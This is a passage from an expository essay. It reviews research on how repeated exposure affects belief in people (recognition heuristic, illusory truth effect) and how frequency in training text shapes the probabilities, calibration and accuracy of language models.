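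A validity of 58% may still be useful if nothing better is available. When students went against the fluency heuristic, presumably because they knew something else about the two names, they were right 59% of the time for cities, 47% for companies and 52% for musicians. The heuristic did at least as well. Hertwig and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because students chose when to go against the heuristic, and those pairs may have been unusually hard.

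### Where coverage misleads

Larger cities tend to be in the news more, but diseases and causes of death often make the news because they are rare or frightening. Pachur and Hertwig (2006), in *On the Psychology of the Recognition Heuristic*, asked people which of two infectious diseases was more common in Germany. Many Germans have heard of leprosy and cholera, which hardly anyone in Germany catches, but fewer have heard of some much more common infections. When people recognized only one of the two diseases, it was the more common one only about 60% of the time. When American students compared the sizes of German cities, the equivalent figure was about 80%.

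In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to compare and estimate how many people die from various causes. Participants overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated quieter ones such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. They tended to judge tornadoes a more common cause of death than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. Combs and Slovic (1979) then counted reports in two American newspapers and found far more coverage of violent deaths than of deaths from disease. A person who judged each cause by how often they had read about it would therefore have made the same mistakes. This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since reporters and readers may both find tornadoes more memorable than asthma.

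The validity of familiarity therefore depends on why things get covered. If editors report on things because they are large or successful, names that appear often will tend to have high values on the criterion, but if they choose things that are unusual, the more frequent name can have the lower value.

### From quantities to statements

None of these studies measured whether familiar statements are more often true. Large cities become familiar partly because they have more people, businesses and events to write about. Being true doesn't make a statement familiar as directly. The earlier arguments about honest speakers and scattered errors give indirect reasons to expect a link, but the 66% validity for city sizes can't replace a measurement on statements.

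Such measurements are scarce. In 2007, Hertwig and colleagues asked two specialists, Piotr Winkielman and Christian Unkelbach, who agreed that researchers had hardly ever analysed the ecological validity of fluency systematically. Psychologists have meanwhile kept measuring how much weight people give the cue, and Ye and colleagues collected 366 estimates of the illusory truth effect.

One reason for the gap is practical. Goldstein notes that recognition validity is defined only for a reference class, a known set of objects from which the questions come, and that a person can rely on it for a particular pair only if that pair is a fair sample from the class. Researchers can list every US city with more than 100,000 inhabitants and look up each population, but they can't list every statement about health that a person has come across. They would have to sample statements from what people read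 and hear, record how often each one occurred, and have someone check whether each is true without relying on its familiarity. The class would also have to be narrow, because a validity averaged over very different claims can mislead, just as a single base rate can.

The experiments by Nahon and colleagues (2021) come closer to the question, but they measured how easily people read statements, not how often people had met them. Ease of reading was related to whether people believed a statement, not to whether it was true. If a person is wrong about something, the false version will presumably feel easier to read, so ease is a poor check on beliefs the person already holds.

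### Whether people follow the cue only where it works

Familiarity has a mixed record as a cue, so it would do less harm if people used it only where it was valid. Goldstein concludes from a decade of research that people tend to follow recognition more when its validity is high, and less when it is low or impossible to judge. For example, some people outside the United States who were asked to choose between Detroit and Milwaukee chose Milwaukee, although they had never heard of it, because they suspected a trick question. In Pachur and Hertwig's study of diseases, participants chose the recognised disease much less consistently than people choose recognised cities. Some knew that a famous disease had almost disappeared, so they did not need a cue.

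The results for cities, companies and musicians fit this conclusion less well. In their third study, Hertwig and colleagues asked 80 students in Berlin to choose the name with the higher value in each pair.

| | Recognition was right | Students followed recognition | Speed was right | Students followed speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84% | 91% | 67% | 74% |
| Companies | 74% | 90% | 60% | 63% |
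| Musicians | 57% | 93% | 56% | 68% |

Recognition was much less valid for musicians than for cities, yet the students followed it at least as often. Some of the agreement between their choices and recognition speed is coincidence, since a student with other good reasons for an answer will often pick the name they recognised faster. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that this would produce agreement of 59% for cities, 53% for companies and 52% for musicians. Actual agreement was higher by 16, 11 and 15 percentage points respectively, so the excess didn't follow validity either. Perhaps the students assumed that the artists they knew must have sold the most records in America. People can adjust only to the validity they believe a cue has, and the students got no information from the experiment that it was low for musicians.

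Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested whether people would still rely on recognition when given a reason not to. They taught 21 students in Chicago that a German city with a team in the top football league is larger than one without in 78% of pairs, and told them which of several well-known cities had no team. The students then judged which was larger, a well-known city without a team or a city they had never heard of. They picked the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases (92%).

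The football evidence only weakly favoured the unrecognised city. From what the students had learned, an unrecognised city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team. If it had one, it had a 78% chance of being the larger city; otherwise, the chance was 50%. The overall chance that the unrecognised city was larger was therefore (5/22) × 0.78 + (17/22) × 0.5, or about 56%. Recognition is right about 80% of the time for German cities among such students, so someone who weighed both cues sensibly would still have chosen the recognised city. The experiment shows that people rely on recognition when weak evidence contradicts it, but doesn't show that they would ignore strong evidence.

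People do worse when the familiarity comes from the experiment itself. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 16 residents of Munich four times over about a month on which of two American cities was larger. The repeated tests made some obscure names familiar. In the final session, when participants compared a city they knew only from the tests with one they had never seen, they chose the one from the tests 74% of the time. They also judged such cities larger than ones they had known before the study 17% of the time, up from 10%. On questions repeated from the first session, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The fall is small and, with 16 people, only just significant on a one-sided test, but it happened even though participants had a month in which they could have looked up the answers.

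Hertwig and colleagues found a similar effect within a single session. Fifty students counted the syllables in city names and said whether the number was odd or even. Later, they judged which of two cities they recognised was larger, and 55% of the time they picked the one whose syllables they had counted. Students who were worse at remembering which names had been in the counting task seemed to be influenced more, although this relationship was not quite significant.

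### Teaching people that ease means falsehood

These experiments gave people little reason to distrust familiarity, but Unkelbach (2007) gave them a strong one in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. He proposed that people have learned from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, and that they could therefore learn the opposite. In a learning phase, he made the easy-to-read statements false and the hard-to-read ones true. Participants then judged new statements and rated the easy-to-read ones as less true, reversing the usual effect.

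The most relevant result for repetition came from a further experiment, which varied ease through the colour contrast between text and background in the learning phase and through repetition in the test. Participants who had learned that clear print went with falsehood rated repeated statements as less true than new ones, so they had apparently learned about the feeling of ease in general and not just about colours. This is strong evidence that the link between ease and truth isn't fixed. However, reversing it took training that consistently paired ease with falsehood, and few people get such prompt and consistent evidence about the claims they read in a newspaper.

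What people infer from repetition also depends on what they are asked. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) reported in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information* that people rate repeated statements as truer when asked about truth, and are more likely to judge that repeated statements have been used as fake news when asked about fake news. If repetition only made statements feel true, it should have made them seem less like fake news. A possible explanation is that fake news circulates by definition, so having seen a statement before is a reason to think it has circulated. People may be using the same cue for both judgments, with some justification in each case.

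### Sources that mostly lie

In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Reed Orchinik, David Rand and Rahul Bhui set out a model of when repetition should raise belief. A source makes a series of statements, choosing from z possible true ones and w possible false ones. Its credibility, α, can be read as how many times more likely it is to make a particular true statement than a particular false one. Each time the source speaks, the probability of a particular true statement is then α / (zα + w), and the probability of a particular false one is 1 / (zα + w). If there are many possible statements, the chance of any one of them not appearing is nearly the same whether it is true or false. The result of seeing a statement n times then simplifies to

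odds of truth after n mentions ≈ odds from plausibility alone × αⁿ

If a statement seems 50% likely to be true and α is 3, its probability rises to 75% after one mention, 90% after two and 96% after three. If α is 1/3, it falls to 25%, 10% and 4%. If α is 1, repetition makes no difference. If the source never made mistakes, one mention would make the statement certain and further mentions would add nothing. Repetition should therefore raise belief when a source is credible but sometimes wrong, and lower it when the source mostly conveys falsehoods. The model also accounts for the diminishing effect of further repetitions.

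The weak point is the power n, which is right only if every mention is a new and independent choice. A politician repeating a slogan, for example, would have to consult the facts again each time. As with the copying discussed earlier, a source that merely repeats itself gives the same evidence as one that speaks once, so the odds should rise by a factor of α once and then stay there.

Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction about unreliable sources in an experiment with 4,947 participants. In three rounds, participants saw news headlines and said whether they would like, share or comment on them. They later rated headlines for truth on a 100-point scale. Of the 16 headlines in the first phase, 12 were true in the high-quality condition and 4 in the low-quality condition. On average, repetition raised belief by about 2.0 percentage points, and the quality of the environment changed this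 effect by about 1.5 points. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that most participants in the low-quality condition showed no illusory truth effect, and some lowered their belief in repeated headlines.

So people did adjust, without any training in how to interpret ease, but the differences were small on a 100-point scale. The design also raises the question of what participants were adjusting to. In both conditions, three of the six repeated headlines were true, so a repeated headline had a 50% chance of being true. The conditions differed in the new headlines shown in the test, of which 75% were true in the high-quality condition and 25% in the low-quality condition.

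| | Repeated headlines that were true | New headlines that were true |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality condition | 50% | 75% |
| Low-quality condition | 50% | 25% |

Within the experiment, a repeated headline was thus less likely to be true than a new one in the high-quality condition, and more likely to be true in the low-quality condition. Participants nevertheless relied on repetition more in the high-quality condition. This isn't necessarily irrational, because they could hardly have noticed the pattern without knowing which headlines were true. It suggests that they were responding to the general quality of the source, as the model predicts, and not to the validity of repetition itself. Outside the laboratory, repetition is usually a better guide to truth when the source is more accurate, but there can be exceptions, for example if a generally accurate newspaper keeps repeating its one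 mistake.

A second experiment, with 2,484 participants, used statements from Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Participants said which of the two they trusted to tell the truth on important issues. Repetition had a larger effect on statements from the politician they trusted, and trust predicted the effect better than the statement's plausibility or whether it was true. This is weaker evidence than the headline experiment, because participants chose whom to trust, and those who trusted Trump may differ in other ways from those who trusted Biden. Orchinik and colleagues also warn that repetition in a laboratory may differ from repetition in everyday life, and call for field tests.

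Advertising offers another test, since most people know it is meant to persuade them. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found the illusory truth effect whether participants' exposure to advertising was low or high. The effect disappeared when participants thought about accuracy as they first read the statements. Thinking about accuracy doesn't always prevent the effect, because Hasher and colleagues' participants rated truth in every session and still showed it, though they may have forgotten their earlier judgments between sessions.

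### When people know better

To adjust to one bad source among several, a person has to remember which statements came from it. In the experiment by Begg and colleagues, the warning about the lying voice failed, apparently because participants had forgotten which voice had made each statement. This need not conflict with the results for mostly false headlines, because the whole environment there was unreliable and participants could distrust every headline they had seen without remembering its source.

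When people forget where they saw a false statement, knowing the right answer often doesn't protect them from finding it more believable. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to accept statements such as "A sari is the name of the short, pleated skirts worn by Scots", even if they could name the kilt when asked. Later studies found similar effects in children and with very easy general knowledge.

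Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of what happens. On one, people first search their memory for the answer, and go by ease or guess only if the search fails. On the other, ease comes first, and people search their memory only if the statement doesn't feel easy. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is

knowledge first: (1 − K) × B

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

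K is the probability that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge. B is the probability that someone who fails to retrieve it says "true", whether because of ease or by guessing. F is the probability that someone answers based on ease, and G is the probability that someone guesses "true".

The two accounts make similar predictions when people know nothing about a statement, but not when they know it is false. Suppose that, without knowledge, people call 50% of new statements and 60% of repeated ones true. In the first account, B rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while in the second, G is 0.5 and F rises from 0 to 0.2. If people can correct a false statement from memory 90% of the time, repetition raises acceptance from 5% to 6% when they use knowledge first, but from 5% to 24% when they use ease first.

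Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first account fitted their data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. In the original knowledge-first model, ease and guessing had the same consequences, so the data could not distinguish them. The model also assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally well for true and false statements. But "Desert animals are often nocturnal, so they sleep during the day" resembles what people have stored in memory, whereas the same sentence ending in "during the night" doesn't. To reject the false version, a person must retrieve the fact and notice the mismatch.

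Once the researchers allowed for this, the two accounts fitted the existing data about equally well. They then ran two new experiments, with 324 participants in total, to distinguish between the accounts. One experiment included obviously false statements, for which the two accounts' predictions differ most. The new data clearly favoured the account in which knowledge comes first.

This would mean that knowledge protects people when they retrieve it. The findings of Fazio and colleagues would still stand, since people often fail to retrieve things they know, especially when a false statement is a poor reminder of them. The disagreement is about how often retrieval fails and how much repetition matters when it succeeds. In ordinary life, a person who could name the kilt if asked, but doesn't think of it when reading the false statement about the sari, is not much better protected than one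 who never knew.

### Many repetitions and few sources

Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice, but a slogan may reach people dozens of times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 in another. Belief kept rising with repetition, roughly as the logarithm of the number of encounters. The second encounter added the most, and later ones added less and less. On an exact logarithmic curve, going from 9 encounters to 27 adds only as much as going from 1 to 3.

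Belief should have stopped rising after the first encounter in the experiment, because the same researchers showed the same sentence each time and repeating it added no new evidence. Instead it kept rising, though the increase flattened. That flattening might be a sensible discount if the repetitions came from different people, since the tenth person to make a claim has often got it from one of the first nine.

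People may fail to keep track of how many sources a claim came from. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver and colleagues (2007) had participants read opinions from members of a group and estimate how widely the group shared them. When one member expressed an opinion three times, participants judged it almost as popular as when three members each expressed it once. The experiment measured perceived popularity, not truth, but the same confusion would also make people worse at judging what is true, since one writer who gives an answer three times provides much less evidence than three independent writers who agree.

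Repetition may even make a source seem more credible, according to four preregistered experiments reported in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025). In the model by Orchinik and colleagues, people use credibility to judge how much weight to give repetition. If repetition itself raises credibility, a source can gain trust by repeating its claims, and that trust will make the next repetition more persuasive.

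## How repetition becomes confidence in a language model

If a claim appears nine times in a language model's pretraining text and its rival appears once, the mathematics of pretraining implies that the model should, in the ideal case, give the claim a probability of 90%, which is its share of the text. Real models depart from this ideal, partly because they learn rare facts badly and partly because developers alter both the text and the model. Psychologists can't predict from the same counts alone how strongly a person would believe the claim.

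### Why a model's probabilities follow the text

Suppose that a prompt occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, and that one completion follows it 900 times and another 100 times. If the model gives the common completion a probability of q and the other 1 − q, the average penalty is

−0.9 × ln q − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to the common completion | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.362 |
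| 90% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.470 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 |

The average penalty is lowest when the model assigns the common completion a probability of 90%. A model that assigned it 99.9% would have about the same average penalty as one that assigned it 50%, because it would incur a penalty of almost 7 each time the other completion appeared.

A model calculates a score for each completion and converts the scores into probabilities. Let q be the probability it gives the common completion. Each time the common completion occurs, training raises its score relative to the other's by an amount proportional to 1 − q. Each time the other completion occurs, training lowers that relative score by an amount proportional to q. If the common completion occurs 900 times and the other 100 times, these changes balance when 900 × (1 − q) = 100 × q, which gives q = 0.9, the common completion's share of the occurrences.

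With any number of completions, the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, has two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the fraction of times the prompt is followed by completion x in the text, and q(x) is the probability the model gives x. The first part depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every completion. The formula doesn't take into account whether a completion is true.

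The probability that minimizes training loss depends on how often a continuation follows a prompt as a share of the prompt's occurrences, so it is 90% for nine times out of ten and for 900 out of 1,000. In practice the total also matters, because each training step changes the parameters only slightly and the same parameters are used to predict everything else in the corpus. A model will usually get closer to the right share for a prompt that occurs 1,000 times than for one that occurs ten times. It can therefore become more confident in a claim because the claim appears more often than its rivals, or because the model has had more chances to learn it.

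*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public, with simple models built by counting which words occur together in that text. When OLMo-2 had to associate years with verb tenses, its predictions followed the distribution in the training text.

### From probabilities to answers

When a model gives the common completion a probability of 90%, how often it answers with that completion depends on how the software chooses. If the software samples completions according to their probabilities, about 900 of 1,000 answers will be the common one. If it always picks the most likely token, all 1,000 will be. A setting called temperature can produce results in between. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the software in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 90% into 98.8%.

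A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than the next. In the earlier example, where 40% of writers gave the true answer and the errors were scattered, a model that matched the writers' shares would be right 40% of the time when sampling, but every time when picking the most likely answer. This is the plurality vote from List and Goodin's theorem, with training texts in place of voters. If the most common completion is false, always picking it gives a wrong answer every time, whereas sampling would sometimes give the true one. Someone who sees only the chosen answer can't tell whether it led by 90 to 10 or by 51 to 49.

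### Four kinds of frequency

When researchers call a fact frequent in training text, they may mean that the text often states the fact, often names its subject, or often names the subject and the answer together. They may also mean that a particular wording is probable. A fact can be frequent in one of these senses but not in another, as some sentences about Dante's birthplace show.

| Sentence | Asserts that Dante was born in Florence | Names Dante | Names Dante and Florence |
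|---|---|---|---|
| Dante was born in Florence. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Florence sent Dante into exile. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dante wrote the *Divine Comedy*. | No | Yes | No |
| The author of the *Divine Comedy* was a Florentine by birth. | Yes | No | No |

The number of assertions is the most relevant to whether repetition indicates truth, but assertions are hard to count because software would have to interpret every sentence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted documents that named both the subject of a question and its correct answer. They then read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none.

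The number of documents containing both a question's subject and its answer predicted a model's accuracy better than the number naming either one. Among questions for which fewer than five documents contained both, accuracy was no longer correlated with the number of documents naming the subject or the number naming the answer.

Some developers use co-occurrence as a substitute for truth. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes training models to be more factual by rewarding sentences whose subject and object often occur close together in Wikipedia. The software identifies the relation between them and then discards it, so "Dante was born in Florence" and "Dante died in Florence" would earn the same reward, although he died in Ravenna. The paper treats the co-occurrence count as only a weak sign of factuality.

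The probability of a wording differs from the probability of an answer, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose each of these wordings has a 20% probability and "Lyon" has 30%. "Lyon" is then the most probable wording, even though the model is twice as likely to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers from a model, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

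### How developers change the counts

Before training a language model, developers usually remove duplicate text, filter out pages that seem low-quality, and include some sources more than once. Each of these steps changes how often a claim occurs in the training data.

Suppose that 850 of the 900 texts with the common completion are copies of one article, while the other 50 and the 100 texts with the rival completion are all different. Removing the duplicates leaves 51 texts with the common completion and 100 with the rival. A quality filter might then remove 31 of the 51 and 10 of the 100, leaving 20 and 90. If 10 of those 90 come from an encyclopedia that the developers include five times, those 10 count as 50, which raises the rival's total to 130.

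| Stage | Common completion | Rival completion | Share of the common completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| After removing copies | 51 | 100 | 34% |
| After filtering | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| After repeating the encyclopedia | 20 | 130 | 13% |

The figures are invented, and the changes could just as well favour a false claim. Removing copies does what the careful reader did in the earlier example of 70 texts repeating one source, but the software looks for matching text, so it will probably miss an error repeated in different words. Filters mostly judge a page's style or origin, not whether its claims are true. Repeating an encyclopedia gives its statements more weight without adding evidence for them. This is sensible if the encyclopedia is more accurate than other sources, but harmful where it is wrong.

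How much these choices matter depends on what one counts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five English-language collections, including a filtered crawl of the web, pages linked from Reddit, and Wikipedia. They ranked trivia questions by how many documents in each collection named both the subject and the answer. The rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so topics that are common in one collection are also common in the others. But they counted only documents with the correct answer, so the ratio of correct to incorrect answers could still differ a great deal between collections.

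### When probability matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model that has little knowledge and gets most questions wrong can still be calibrated if its confidence is low.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining might produce calibration. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. It could reduce its average penalty by lowering the probability of its top answer in all such cases, and training should find an improvement this simple. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. In both arguments, the penalty depends on the answers in the text, so a model's confidence should match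 the truth only where the text does. If 90% of texts repeat the same falsehood, the model should be about 90% confident in it.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions, drawing 50 answers to each question. Almost all of the base models, those with only pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

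Later training often breaks the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained on example answers, using the same kind of penalty as pretraining, were better calibrated than one trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

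Reinforcement learning makes answers more probable when they earn a high reward, and a simple example shows how this could cause overconfidence. Suppose the common completion has a 90% chance of being right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. A model that gives the common completion with probability s earns an average of

0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

This is highest when s is 100%, whereas the pretraining penalty was lowest at 90%. Saying "I don't know" gets no credit, so guessing always has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined also gave no credit for that answer.

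Reasoning step by step can instead make models underconfident. When base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers than its accuracy would justify. Worse calibration doesn't always mean more errors. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces some of the mistakes that models copy from text, including common misconceptions.

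### Exposure in an open corpus

Researchers can rarely count how often something appears in a model's training text, because most developers keep that text private. The OLMo models are an exception. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two of them, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They counted how often the text named people, places, organisations, works of art and products, including by their alternative names. For each type, they started with 5,000 names from the database Wikidata and kept the 200 with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest, 2,000 in all.

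They then asked the models to score each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and, separately, to choose the more popular of two names. They converted these choices into a ranking. They used Wikipedia page views up to the end of 2024 as an outside measure of popularity. The table gives the average rank correlation of each measure with the count in the training text.

| Measure of popularity | All names | 200 least frequent | 200 most frequent |
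|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Scores, 7 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Comparisons, 7 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Scores, 32 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Comparisons, 32 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The models' judgments clearly reflect how often names occurred in the text, and the larger model's judgments reflect it more. But the correlations in the first column overstate how finely the models track frequency, because the researchers left out the middle of the range. A judge who perfectly separated the famous half from the obscure half, but guessed the order within each, would reach about 0.75. The other two columns are a better guide, and the correlations there are modest.

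Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their figures don't establish this, because every correlation they give is with exposure. They would also need to give the correlation between the models' judgments and page views.

The study resembles Goldstein and Gigerenzer's work on cities, but uses the corpus in place of the newspaper. Like that work, it concerns a quantity and doesn't show whether claims that occur often in the corpus are true.

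### Frequency and accuracy

Other studies test whether models are more accurate about things that their training text mentions more often. Kandpal and colleagues found a strong relationship. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who answered questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests they are not. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant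 documents. It hardly fell on those that had few, because the first model had mostly failed to learn those answers. The second model also trained for fewer steps, but this wouldn't easily explain why accuracy fell more when more documents were removed. The experiment is good evidence that the documents themselves had made the model more accurate.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to estimate how much is written about a subject on the web. They created roughly 14,000 questions from facts in Wikidata, many on obscure subjects, and tested ten models. GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, only slightly more than the 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters. Larger models had mainly learned more about popular subjects.

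The effect of popularity varied with the kind of question. It made little difference when a question asked which country something was in, perhaps because models could guess the country from the name. Models also tended to fall back on common answers, such as "red" when asked for a colour.

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to make errors about rare facts, even when their training corpus contains no false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthdays appear in it only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would then be about people whose birthdays don't appear in the corpus. A model that matches the distribution of birthday statements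 must also produce birthdays for these people, and with 365 dates to choose from, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

More recent studies have found the same general pattern. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell as subjects became more obscure, though even on popular subjects it was only 48% in the paper's general set of questions. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a text mentions something under any name from how often it uses the name that appears in the question. Both frequencies were positively correlated with the accuracy of Pythia-12B, an older model whose training text is public, but the correlation was stronger for the first.

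All these studies test whether a model correctly answers questions with known answers. They show that a model is more trustworthy on subjects that its training text covers well, but not that a frequent claim is more likely to be true than a rare one. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, counted how often the right answer occurred but not how often wrong answers did.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the experiments on city sizes. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, they asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The OLMo-2 training text mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million, so a model that went by frequency would wrongly choose France. Across countries, mentions and area correlate at 0.62 (on logarithmic scales), so frequency is a useful but unreliable cue.

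Chan and colleagues tested how well they could predict the models' choices at each stage of training from name frequency, the order of the two names in the question, and the true values. Small models with 163 million parameters first chose the more frequent name, then favoured whichever name came first or last, and finally chose the correct one. They reached the last stage only if the researchers added enough example comparisons to the training text. The early reliance on frequency became much weaker when the researchers evened out how often the text mentioned each country.

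The larger OLMo-2 models went through similar stages without added examples, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare the areas of countries correctly. At the earliest stage available for the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. This was true even for eight of the nine kinds that asked for the smaller or lower value, where the more frequent name was usually wrong.

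The small models came to rely less on frequency, but late in training they were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that evening out the counts also meant choosing different texts, so some of the improvement could have come from a change of subject matter.

### Repetition inside the prompt

A statement can also recur within the text a user gives a model. This repetition doesn't change the model's parameters, so any effect disappears when the model starts again without that text. It is still the form of repetition closest to the experiments on people.

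In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Participants first rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful the statements were), then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. The second prompt to GPT-3 included its earlier ratings because the model would otherwise have had no access to them.

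When participants had first rated a statement for something other than truth, seeing it before raised its truth rating on a 1-to-6 scale. For a statement that would otherwise have received a neutral 3.5, the increase was 0.26 points in people (about 5% of the scale's range) and 0.54 in GPT-3 (about 11%). The effect was larger for statements that seemed less true. By the fitted line, a statement that GPT-3 would have rated 2 gained about 0.8 points, and one it would have rated 5 gained about 0.3. Repetition didn't raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment, in people or in GPT-3.

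The effect of repetition on truth ratings disappeared when the first rating had also been for truth. In people, this might be because they had already thought about whether the statement was true. GPT-3 could have copied the earlier rating from the prompt, so the result may have different causes in people and in the model.

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) used the same 100 statements with four newer models in a simulation of social media. Each model saw five feeds of four posts and could comment on, share or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the others appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

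| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma and Qwen rated repeated statements about one point truer, or roughly 16% of the range. The effect was small in Llama and not statistically significant in GPT-5-nano. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's results to a general effect of exposure, since its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings.

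This distinction is less clear than it seems. Gemma also rated repeated statements as more important and more cheerful, which neither the people nor GPT-3 had done in the earlier study. In Qwen, repetition raised truth ratings more than interest or sentiment ratings, so the conclusion that its effect wasn't specific to truth depends on the importance ratings alone. The models' own comments also remained in the text before the ratings, so sharing a post or commenting on it approvingly might have raised a model's later rating, apart from any effect of repetition.

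Differences between feeds, meaning the posts that surrounded a statement, accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for another 24%. Repetition, the choice of model and the quality being rated accounted for only about 6% combined. The three open models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is also small. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because they run quickly enough to simulate many users, and they caution that larger models, or models that reason before answering, might respond differently.

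## What a model learns when its training text contradicts itself

If a right and a wrong answer occur equally often in the training text, a model that matched the text would give each a probability of 50%. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so answers that follow a pattern across questions may be easier to learn. Correct solutions to mathematics problems, unlike scattered errors, all follow the same rules, so training might favour correct solutions even when they are no more frequent.

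Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Krestnikov has since revised it and withdrawn several of its original claims.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

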